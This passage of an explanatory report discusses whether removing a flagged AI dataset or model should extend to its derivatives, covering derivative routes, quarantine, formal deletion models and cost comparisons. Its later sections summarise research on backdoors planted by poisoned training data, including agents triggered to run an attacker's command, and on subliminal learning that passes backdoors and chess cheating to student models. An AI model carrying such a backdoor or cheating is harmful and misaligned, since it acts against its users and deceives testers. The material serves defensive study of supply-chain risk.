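# Whether removing a flagged AI dataset or model should extend to what was built from it

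## What counts as a derivative, and what removal can mean

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems seldom start from nothing. They filter datasets that others have collected and further train models that others have released. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is a typical case. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. A filter selected the images that a scoring program rated as attractive. According to a surviving copy of the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers took the weights of version 1.2 (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves) and trained them for another 595,000 steps on the filtered subset. Other people built on the result. *DiffusionLAIR SD1.5* is a fine-tuned version, meaning that somebody trained the existing model further. This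 training changed the part that forms the image, to suit people's tastes better, and left the part that reads the user's text as it was. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) recounts that thousands of hobbyists made their own variants. Many of these were adapters, small add-on files that, for example, give the model a new drawing style.

In December 2023, the organisation behind the LAION-5B dataset withdrew it after researchers found that some of its links led to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By then, a filtered subset of the dataset and a model built from it had been in circulation for more than a year. Should the withdrawal also have covered them, along with the model's fine-tuned versions and adapters?

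When someone makes a dataset or model from another, the original is the parent and the new one is the derivative. Together they form a lineage, which often looks like a web because a derivative can have several parents. *DiffusionLAIR SD1.5*, for example, descends from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a dataset of people's choices between generated pictures, and a second model that predicts such choices. A flag is a recorded finding or suspicion that a dataset, model or single item is illegal, harmful, unreliable or unlawfully obtained.

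### How people make derivatives

Most derivatives come about in one of eleven ways. They differ in what physically passes from the parent.

| Route | What the maker does | What passes to the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Uploads an identical copy elsewhere | Every item, or every weight |
| Subset | Selects some items of a dataset | The selected items, unchanged |
| Relabelling | Writes new labels or captions | The items, without their old labels |
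| Merged collection | Pools several datasets | The items of each parent, less any that a filter drops |
| Training | Adjusts a model's weights until its output fits the data | No files; patterns, and sometimes memorised items, in the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training from the parent's weights | The parent's weights, somewhat altered |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on while the parent stays fixed | None of the parent's weights; a set of corrections that fits only them |
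| Model merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging | A share of each parent's weights |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory | All the weights, less precisely |
| Distillation | Trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs | Outputs only |
| Synthetic data | Collects a model's outputs as a dataset | Outputs only |

When the derivative is a dataset, anyone with both its list of contents and its parent's can in principle check whether it contains a flagged picture. It is harder to know that the dataset has a parent. Ciston's (2025) guide to working with datasets advises users to find out whether a dataset is a sample of a larger one or a compilation of older ones, because withdrawn datasets can remain inside others.

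That comparison doesn't work for a trained model, because nobody can search a file of weights for a photograph. Ciston nonetheless writes that traces of the training data stay in a model "no matter how it is used next". That is a reasonable default, but it leaves open how strong the traces are and whether they matter for a given flag.

The most common kind of adapter takes its name from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of the parent model is a grid, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much smaller grids, B (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 4,096 columns). Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, and the adapted layer uses W + BA. The adapter file holds only B and A, which total 65,536 numbers for this layer. On GPT-3, a language model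 with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

An adapter file would therefore stop working if every copy of its parent disappeared, even if the adapter itself was unchanged. But its maker can also do the addition once and save W + BA as a complete model. *Pramana* (2026), a project on logical reasoning in language models, released its work in both forms, with the adapter alone in one repository and the complete model in another. The two behave alike, but deleting the parent would disable only the first, a difference that a removal rule will miss if it treats "adapters" as one class.

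Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, preserves nearly everything. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports a relative error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent each time its pipeline adds an adapter to the parent and rounds the sum to four bits again, which allows only 16 distinct values. A hazard spread through the parent's weights would probably survive that, but a small late change may not. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) cites work in which rounding after a merge erased what the adapter had added. A change lost this way could be a harmful one or a repair. Among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, quantised ones accounted for 12.2 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8 per cent the year before, according to Longpre and colleagues.

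The physical case for calling a model a derivative is weakest with distillation and synthetic data. The new model receives neither the original's weights nor its training data, and its internal design may be quite different. The licence for Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), still counts such models as derivatives. Its definition covers any model trained on the original's output "to perform similarly to the Model", and expressly includes distillation and synthetic data. On a plain reading, it excludes a model that learned from a few generated pictures for an unrelated purpose. Open-source lawyers and developers dispute whether a licence can bind distilled models at all, and a forum thread called *Distillation and OSS Licensing* discusses a draft licence with a very similar clause. Hosts mostly do not record this kind of descent. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation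 describes metadata for four relations between a model and its parent (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version), but none for distillation.

### From a warning label to destruction

The mildest response to a flag is a warning label. On Hugging Face, a model's owner can add a tag that makes visitors click through a notice before they see the page. Labels are more effective when software can read them. PyPI (2025), the public registry for Python code, now publishes each project's status in a form that installation programs can check, so a company can decide which statuses to accept. No comparable signal automatically reaches users of models trained on a flagged AI dataset, but one is technically possible where the lineage is on record.

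The next option is restricted access, or gating, in which a host requires users to accept conditions or identify themselves before they download. Longpre and colleagues put gated models at a little over 3.6 per cent of downloads. Meta's Llama family is the best-known example. Gating usually has nothing to do with a flag, but it leaves the host with a list of who took a copy, which is useful later.

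Quarantine is a reversible block on access or use while somebody examines the flag. The best working example is from PyPI, which hosts Python software packages. Until 2024 its administrators' main tool against malicious code was deleting the whole project, which they could hardly ever undo. *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes an alternative in which the project disappears from the index that installers use, its owner cannot change it, researchers can still see its status, and an administrator can restore it. Between August and the end of December 2024 the administrators quarantined about 140 projects. They cleared one, whose owner had broken a rule against disguised code and then fixed the problem, and removed the others. Someone had reported each of these projects directly. There is much less reason to suspect a dataset or model quarantined only because of its parent, so a host should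 expect to clear a far larger share of those, and quarantine would do more than delay removal.

PyPI also accepted some over-blocking, or blocking things that do not carry the hazard behind the flag. An attacker who takes over an established project may poison only its newest release, but quarantine applies to the whole project, including older releases. The developers judged this case too rare to justify a more complicated system and said they would watch for it.

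Removal stops a host from distributing a model or dataset but doesn't affect copies that people already have. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, took down its page for the model in 2024. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page now offers a file with the same hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, along with a version at half the numerical precision. When Longpre and colleagues ranked models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, two re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth, with 3.5 per cent of downloads between them. Some of those downloads were presumably automatic, but the takedown still did little to reduce the model's availability.

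The European Union's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines withdrawal as any measure to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93* text, current to July 2026, the Commission can make a graded set of requests to providers of general-purpose models: comply with the ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it, or recall it.

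Anything that people can download is hard to recall because the publisher rarely knows who the users are. The dataset makers in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) often relied on counting citations, and could not always tell whether a paper had used their data or only discussed the ideas behind it. The study recommends that users register before access. The Stable Diffusion licence instead reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms provide for a kind of recall, but the licensor has no way to act on a file of weights on someone's own computer.

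In the most extreme form of removal, a regulator or court orders a developer to destroy a model because of the data used to build it. Lawyers call this model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The order binds the party it names, but anyone else who has already downloaded the model keeps their copy unless the order also covers them.

### Why the reason for the flag matters

Illegal images are the clearest example of a hazard confined to particular items in a dataset. A subset that contains none of them has nothing illegal in it, even if the parent dataset does. A model trained on the dataset is harder to classify. It stores no image files, but it may have learned from the illegal images how to produce similar ones. Removing everything derived from the dataset would remove both the subset and the model, while checking only for illegal image files would clear both, perhaps wrongly in the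 model's case.

Privacy flags spread differently because a person's data may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, and the person may ask for erasure years later. Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, a note for the French data protection authority CNIL, describe a dataset with personal data, a model trained on it, a second model made from the first, and a third made from the second. They call each later model "likely" to contain the data too. They offer no measurements to support this, though it is the premise of their project to map family trees of models.

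People tend to confuse two kinds of copyright complaint. One is about content, either protected works in the dataset or the model's ability to reproduce them. The other is about how the developer acquired the works, for example by downloading books from a pirate library. Testing the model's outputs can help assess the first complaint but can't resolve the second, because a model that never reproduces a line of any book may still have been built from an unlawful copy.

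Bad data, such as wrong labels or duplicates, is the only kind of flagged problem that making a derivative may fix. A relabeled dataset is a derivative without the fault, so removing it along with its parent would discard the corrected version. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) allows for this with a scale that runs from updating the faulty parts to complete withdrawal. However, a model trained on the wrong labels may go on making the same mistakes.

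An attacker can hide a behaviour in a model, often by adding doctored examples to its training data, and set it off with a secret trigger. This planted behaviour, or backdoor, can remain in fine-tuned and quantised copies of the model. People who inspect a copy usually do not know the trigger, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

Dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, is a property of the model and need not come from any particular item of data. A quantised copy of a dangerous model will mostly keep the capability, while a small student model that learned from the same model only how to summarise news may have none of it. Fine-tuning can also make a derivative more dangerous than its parent by removing the tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the lack of a flag on the parent doesn't show that its derivatives are safe.

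All of this depends on the reason for removal being public. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) discusses six prominent dataset retractions, three of which came with no explanation. Anyone holding a subset of one of those three cannot tell whether it contains the hazard.

### Four candidate rules

Under no propagation, a flag affects only the parent, and every derivative stays available until someone flags it separately. Blanket propagation extends the parent's treatment to every derivative without examining any of them. Under a rebuttable presumption, a host or regulator treats each derivative as carrying the hazard until its maker shows that it does not. Under per-derivative reassessment, someone examines each derivative for the hazard and treats it according to the result.

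The first rule is easy to apply, but it leaves mirrors online, which is hard to defend for illegal images. Blanket propagation removes the mirrors, but it also removes the relabelled dataset that fixed the problem. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to makers, many of them hobbyists who may have lost interest in the project long ago. Reassessment avoids both kinds of error if the tests are good, but somebody has to pay for them on a platform with some two million models.

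Some licences already impose a mild form of blanket propagation. The Stable Diffusion licence lets people release derivatives on other terms, provided that the original use restrictions still apply to every derivative, however remote. These restrictions may not be passed on reliably. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive as models are built from other models. A derivative with a new licence label does not necessarily breach the original licence, but a user who sees only that label would not learn of the original restrictions.

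Every rule except the first also depends on knowing what was built from what, and for training data that information is becoming harder to get. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models whose makers disclosed training data that others could obtain fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025.

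## Formal models of how far a deletion should reach

Blanket propagation can be defined on a graph that has a point for every dataset and model and an arrow from each parent to each of its derivatives. Nothing can be its own ancestor, so the arrows never form a cycle, and the graph is called a directed acyclic graph. A derivative is reachable from a flagged parent if a chain of arrows of any length leads from the parent to it. Blanket propagation removes the parent and everything reachable from it.

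If the graph is complete, a computer can quickly list the reachable derivatives. *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a graph for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. The method searches for the models trained on the unwanted data, then alters every model descended from them. When classifiers were made to forget one category, their accuracy on that category fell to zero, while accuracy on the others averaged 94.53 per cent. This method is less drastic than removal because the models stay available, but it reaches just as far because it treats every descendant as affected.

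However, a reachable derivative may not carry the hazard. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) follows one small language model on Hugging Face whose original weights file is in a format that can run an attacker's code when opened. The model has 24 fine-tuned children, and 82 applications hosted on the site use it. An application that opens the original file is exposed, but a child saved in a safer format presumably isn't, even though it is just as reachable.

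*On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023) studied ordinary software, covering about three million package versions in Maven, a public store of Java code. Roughly a million of them depended, directly or through other packages, on one with a known security flaw, but only about 14,000 contained code that could call the flawed part. The number of package versions a flaw reached was also a poor guide to how many it affected. A flaw in a networking library reached 142,177 versions and affected 90, while one in a library called dom4j reached 47,820 and affected 1,438. The same ratios shouldn't be expected for AI models, because a fine-tuned model starts from all of its parent's weights, whereas a Java program may never call the flawed function in a package it depends on.

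*Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) gives a finer rule than reachability, developed for data-processing pipelines. Deleting a record also deletes anything that has lost all its sources and anything that needed the record jointly with others, and this repeats until there is nothing more to delete. If the rule were applied to AI, deleting a model would also delete its adapters, because an adapter works only together with its parent model. A collection pooled from five datasets would survive the loss of one, without that dataset's items. The rule fits a model trained on that collection badly, because the model could have existed without the deleted dataset, but with different weights, and finding those weights means training it again. The rule also depends only on whether a derivative could exist without its parent, so it would delete a harmless adapter.

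Database researchers use the term "deletion propagation" for a problem that runs in the opposite direction, from the derivative back to the parent. *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (Makhija and Gatterbauer, 2024) studies how to choose which source records to delete so that a result disappears from a query's output, with as few side effects as possible.

### Putting weights on the links

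A yes-or-no arrow doesn't distinguish a complete mirror from a dataset that took three items from its parent. An obvious improvement is to put a number on each arrow, which is feasible for datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from 83 popular datasets for training language models and reconstructed a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. One of the 83, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95 per cent of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. The questions came in through other datasets, and Caco-1.3M's makers had never added the test themselves.

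Measuring taint by degree doesn't by itself limit how far it spreads, as work on tracing stolen bitcoins has shown. Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson (2019), in *Tendrils of Crime*, describe two older methods. If a wallet holds three stolen coins and seven clean ones, the "poison" method treats everything spent from it as stolen, and the "haircut" method treats everything as 30 per cent stolen. They ran both on some large thefts from 2014 and found that by 2017, more than 90 per cent of active wallets carried some taint. Their own solution borrows an English court's rule of 1816, under which the first money into an account is the first out, so the total amount of taint never grows. That works for coins because each can be in only one place. Copying an illegal image creates a second illegal image, so a weighted AI lineage needs some kind of cut-off instead.

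The most relevant proposal for a formal model is Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues' *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, a short paper from April 2026. Its running example is a table of five employees, one of whom wants their salary band deleted. Blanking the cell achieves little, because the three other employees at the same level are all in band B4 and a reader can infer the missing value from that. Team and job title are a weaker clue, since two of the three colleagues who share both are in B4 and the third is in B5.

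A yes-or-no model has to count that weaker clue either as certain or as nothing. If it counts as certain, the firm must also delete the employee's team or title, and applying the same reasoning to every weak clue would remove much of the row. If it counts as nothing, it stays, along with every other weak clue, and their combined effect can be large. Suppose an outsider gives a particular salary band a 10 per cent chance, and ten independent clues each multiply the odds by 1.3. Together they raise the chance to about 60 per cent, even though no single clue looks worth deleting.

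Chakraborty and colleagues propose three changes. Each dependency would get a weight for how much it reveals. The operator would promise a leakage bound, which limits how far the remaining data may shift an outsider's belief about the deleted value. The promise would apply to a declared scope, such as a fixed set of reports and query types, so the operator would not have to account for every possible use. Planning software would then look for the least disruptive set of changes that stays within the bound and issue a certificate explaining why it does.

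The bound covers two sources of leakage. One is the data that remains, and the other is the pattern of deletions. Suppose team and title predict salary only from band B3 upwards. If the firm deletes both to protect somebody, an observer learns that the person is probably in B3 or above. The paper also allows for dependencies that the operator doesn't know about:

total leakage ≤ leakage through modelled dependencies + leakage through unmodelled ones

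The operator can control only the first term and has to estimate the second or report it as a remaining risk. The same is true for AI lineage, where the unmodelled dependencies include every derivative whose maker never named a dataset or model it was built from.

Very little of this exists yet. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the part that does, an earlier mechanism that deletes the fewest extra cells needed to ensure that nobody can infer more about the deleted value than they could before someone entered it. Suppose a database contains the rule that people in Irvine have one of two area codes. If an operator entered Alice's area code before her city, deleting the code means deleting the city as well. If the city came first, it can stay, because it had already narrowed her area code to two options. In tests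 on five datasets, the mechanism made few extra deletions on average. But it treats each dependency as either present or absent. The 2026 paper lists weighted dependencies, declared scopes and the planner as open problems, and reports no experiments on them.

### What does not carry over to trained models

A database operator can delete a cell and check that it is gone, but a model's weights have no separate cell for each training item. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing data's influence on the weights from suppressing certain outputs, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable. In practice, many methods only suppress outputs. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and, in most cases, could restore much of the information that was supposed to have been forgotten. *SoK* (2025) finds that complete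 and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee for language models.

The links are also harder to measure. The weight on an arrow from a dataset to a model should reflect how different the model would have been without that dataset. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the data, but the aim is to avoid retraining. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) states that existing shortcuts depend on heuristics or stand-in models, and that their results often correlate only weakly with the true effect. It offers a new method with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that training is stable, and the developer has to store data equivalent to many trained models.

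Tracking who contributed to each record solves much of the problem before training, but much less of it afterwards. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) tracked the contributors to 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia. One contributor had worked on 99 of them, so deleting the whole dataset at their request would remove 101 times as many records as necessary. With record-level tracking, an operator can mark just those 99 as revoked and undo the mark later. But when Xue trained a model on material generated from such pages and then applied unlearning to exactly the right records, the better of two methods still left the model able to complete between 50 and 88 per cent of the answers it should have forgotten.

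In at least one case, deletion provably need not spread to what was built from the data. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets a strict standard. After a deletion, the data holder's memory and its communications with everyone else must look almost exactly as they would have if the person had never supplied the data. Giving the data to an outsider breaks this standard, so no publisher of an open dataset could meet it, although the paper also offers a weaker version for holders who pass deletion requests on. But a holder can meet the strict standard and still keep the output of a differentially private algorithm, meaning one whose output barely changes when a small part of its input does, provided that the request doesn't cover too much of the data. A model trained with such an algorithm could therefore be kept when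 one person withdraws, but this result wouldn't justify keeping it when the flag covers a large part of the training set.

The database research also addresses a narrower problem than most flags raise. Its bound limits what people can infer about a deleted value, which suits a privacy complaint, but it has no obvious equivalent for a planted backdoor or a complaint that the developer downloaded the books illegally.

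### An illustrative comparison of costs

How far removal should reach also depends on how much harm mistakes do. In an invented example, a flagged parent has 100 derivatives, and 5 of them carry the hazard, but nobody knows which. Withdrawing a derivative causes its users a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a hazardous one available causes a loss of H units. Testing adds a loss of 0.1 units per derivative. The test misses 20 per cent of the hazardous derivatives and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the clean ones.

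Leaving everything available gives a loss of 5H, and withdrawing everything gives a loss of 100. Testing gives a loss of 23.5 + H: 10 for the tests, 13.5 for withdrawing the 4 hazardous derivatives it catches and the 9.5 clean ones it wrongly flags on average, and H for the hazardous one it misses. At H = 10, the losses are 50, 100 and 33.5, so testing is best. At H = 100, they are 500, 100 and 123.5, and withdrawing everything is best because the one missed derivative adds as much loss as withdrawing all hundred.

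In general, let p be the share of derivatives that carry the hazard, t the cost of a test, m the share of hazardous derivatives that it misses, and f the share of clean ones that it condemns. All costs are in units of one withdrawal. The average cost per derivative is then:

- leave: pH
- withdraw: 1
- test: t + w + pmH, where w = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f is the share withdrawn after testing

Testing is better than leaving everything in place when H is above (t + w) / [p(1 − m)], and better than withdrawing everything when H is below (1 − t − w) / (pm). In the example, these limits are about 5.9 and 76.5. If the test is so inaccurate or expensive that the first limit exceeds the second, testing is never the best choice, and the host should withdraw everything once H is above 1/p, which is 20 here.

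The upper limit depends mostly on the miss rate. Eliminating false alarms would raise it only from 76.5 to 86, while cutting the miss rate from 20 to 5 per cent, with false alarms unchanged, would raise it to 303. For severe hazards, a host choosing between two tests should therefore usually prefer the one with the lower miss rate, even if it wrongly flags more clean derivatives.

Doctors face the same choice between doing nothing, treating at once and testing first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. In the example with H = 10, testing is best for a derivative whose chance of carrying the hazard is between 2.7 and 29.6 per cent. With H = 100, the range is 0.25 to 3.9 per cent, and the average chance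 of 5 per cent lies just above it.

Weighted lineage would help here. Suppose the records divide the 100 derivatives into 10 close ones, such as mirrors and quantised copies, containing 4 of the 5 hazards, and 90 distant ones containing the fifth. At H = 100, a host could withdraw the close group for 10 units and test the distant group for about 38.7. The total of 48.7 is less than half that of blanket withdrawal. At H = 10, the host need not test anything, because withdrawing the close group and leaving the rest comes to 20 units, against 33.5 for testing all 100. Both results depend on the records correctly identifying which derivatives are close.

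### Quarantine while the tests run

The example so far assumes that tests give instant results. Suppose instead that testing takes up the first tenth of the period over which harm and lost use build up, and that both build up evenly. If the derivatives stay available during testing, the hazardous ones do a tenth of their harm before the host can withdraw any of them. If the host quarantines all 100 during testing, it prevents that harm, but users lose a tenth of the use they would have had from the clean ones.

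| Policy | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| Withdraw all | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Test, instant results | 33.5 | 73.5 | 123.5 |
| Test, available meanwhile | 36.2 | 92.2 | 162.2 |
| Test, quarantined meanwhile | 41.2 | 77.2 | 122.2 |

Quarantine changes the cost of testing by 0.1 × (100 − 5H), so it lowers that cost when H is above 20. Withdrawing everything also becomes better than leaving everything at this point, because quarantine is a short blanket withdrawal. Quarantine also widens the range in which testing is worthwhile. If the derivatives stay available during a slow test, blanket withdrawal costs less than testing once H passes about 56. Quarantine raises that threshold to about 75.

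These calculations assume that a tenth of the time means a tenth of the loss, but a company whose product stops working for a week may lose far more than a week's business. If nobody does the testing, quarantine becomes removal without anyone having decided on it.

### What the sums leave out

The easiest omission to fix is copies that the host can't reach. If half the harm continues through copies people already hold, withdrawal prevents only the other half. The unavoidable harm is the same under every policy, so only the preventable harm affects the choice. With H = 100 and half of it preventable, the loss is 500 from leaving everything in place, 350 from withdrawing everything and 323.5 from testing. Testing is now the best policy, although the hazard is as severe as before. A host therefore has less reason to withdraw everything when it has less control over existing copies.

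Irreversible harm is harder to handle this way, because the model multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and weighs the product against users' inconvenience. Many people would refuse that trade for images of child abuse, and in many countries the law forbids it. A host can represent this refusal by setting H extremely high, but it has then made the decision before using the model. Averages can also mislead in a milder way. If the five hazardous derivatives are near-identical copies, a test will tend to catch all of them or none. The expected loss is unchanged, but the host now has a one-in-five chance of leaving all five available.

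The example also counts every withdrawal as a loss of 1 unit, but taking down a model that supports hundreds of adapters causes a greater loss than taking down one that nobody has built on. It doesn't distinguish between losses to the host, the maker and the users, although a court weighing the proportionality of an order would.

Finally, the model treats the 100 derivatives as fixed, but makers would respond to the rule. Under blanket propagation, naming a flagged or doubtful parent would put a maker's own work at risk, so some makers would stop naming parents. The host would then find fewer derivatives to withdraw, and the hazardous ones it missed would stay up. If the host pays for testing instead, makers have little reason to choose parents carefully.

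## Experiments on what passes from a parent to its derivatives

A host deciding whether to leave a derivative up, test it or withdraw it needs some idea of how likely the derivative is to carry the hazard. Controlled experiments partly answer this. Researchers plant a hazard in a dataset or model, or start with a known one, then make a derivative using a single method and measure how much of the hazard passes to it. Nearly all of this work uses language models. None of the experiments below involves abuse imagery, so they are weak evidence about image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

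### From poisoned documents to a model

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), the largest experiment on poisoned training text up to that time. The researchers trained 72 large language models (LLMs) from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Larger models were trained on much more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the researchers tested the same numbers of poisoned documents (100, 250 and 500) at every size.

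A hundred documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 200 in all of these models after the trigger. Even a rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

Lineage records that weight each link by its share of the data will round 0.00016 per cent to zero, yet that share is enough to plant this backdoor. The count of poisoned documents is a better guide. Because the count matters, a subset can lose the hazard. A random tenth of the poisoned dataset would contain about 25 of the 250 documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor, so a model trained only on that tenth would probably behave normally. Souly and colleagues did not test subsets, though, and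 a filter that favoured the poisoned documents would keep more of them.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the poisoning happened during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

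### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A backdoor in a parent model matters for its fine-tuned versions only if it survives the extra training. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The trigger worked almost every time at first, then less and less often. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they drew no general rule from only three such runs. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a product.

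In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages, first with worked examples, then with comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for completing tasks correctly. This produced agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

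In the largest model, a trigger made of ordinary-looking text worked on 92.7 per cent of prompts. Clean training barely changed the rate, which was 92.0 per cent after the first of the three stages. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the final rate was only 10.5 per cent. All these figures favour the attacker because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The ordinary-looking trigger worked less often in smaller models, on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent of prompts, and a different style of poisoned document reduced the largest model's rate to 3.2 per cent.

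Without the trigger, the poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary tasks, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models. A tester who didn't know the trigger would almost certainly judge such a derivative safe. In the earlier invented example of 100 derivatives, a test that misses nine in ten hazardous derivatives is never the best choice, however severe the harm. A host that suspects such a backdoor therefore has to rely on lineage or on tests that examine the model's internals.

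Earlier results are also mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts that in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The same paper lists several studies that tried clean fine-tuning as an easy remedy. Whether a behaviour survives seems to depend on the behaviour itself, the trigger, how the attacker planted it and the size of the model. A host given a stranger's fine-tuned model may know none of these, so further training on clean data is a poor reason to clear it.

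### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It complicates the argument that distillation ought to be safer than fine-tuning because only the teacher's outputs pass to the student. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction saying that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction. This student tends to name the owl as its favourite animal, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

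The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. When a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from numbers that GPT-4.1 produced, it did not pick up the preference. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with a practical skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, which the original did badly, and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron model did not learn to count letters from these answers, getting 9.5 per cent of the test questions right, against 9.8 per cent before. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 per cent, so it was capable of learning the skill.

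Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why the base model matters. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers compared the activations with and without the instruction:

steering vector = average activations with the instruction − average activations without it

Adding this vector to an ordinary copy of the model makes it act as if it had received the instruction. It also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in ways unrelated to owls. A student with the same internal design and starting weights can predict those changes better by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. A model with a different design or starting weights represents concepts differently, so learning to predict the numbers doesn't give it that preference.

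Several tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the corresponding shift in a finished student removed more than half of the trait. Applying a vector taken from OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to OLMo itself made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had generated.

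#### How robust the effect is

Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports it in open models when students were trained through LoRA adapters, but not when training could change all the weights. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter and the system prompt. One Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with adapter training.

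On this evidence, a fully fine-tuned student is less of a concern than one trained through an adapter. But adapters are very common, and the most consistent results in the original study came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

Traits other than a liking for animals can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues found that students sharing the teacher's base model improved at letter counting from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the teacher scored 95.2 per cent. Another teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers it generated, answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never on the others. A third teacher cheated at chess in nearly every game, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the model they started from.

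In the backdoor and cheating experiments, however, the students trained on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens, which gave them more to learn from than its answers alone. A company distilling its own model has these probabilities, but someone who downloads a synthetic dataset usually doesn't. When the student had only the numbers the teacher generated, the backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences, compared with about 90,000 before, and its success rate peaked at 17.0 per cent before falling to 8.5. Ordinary synthetic datasets are therefore less effective at passing on such behaviour, but they are still not safe.

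#### Exceptions to the shared base

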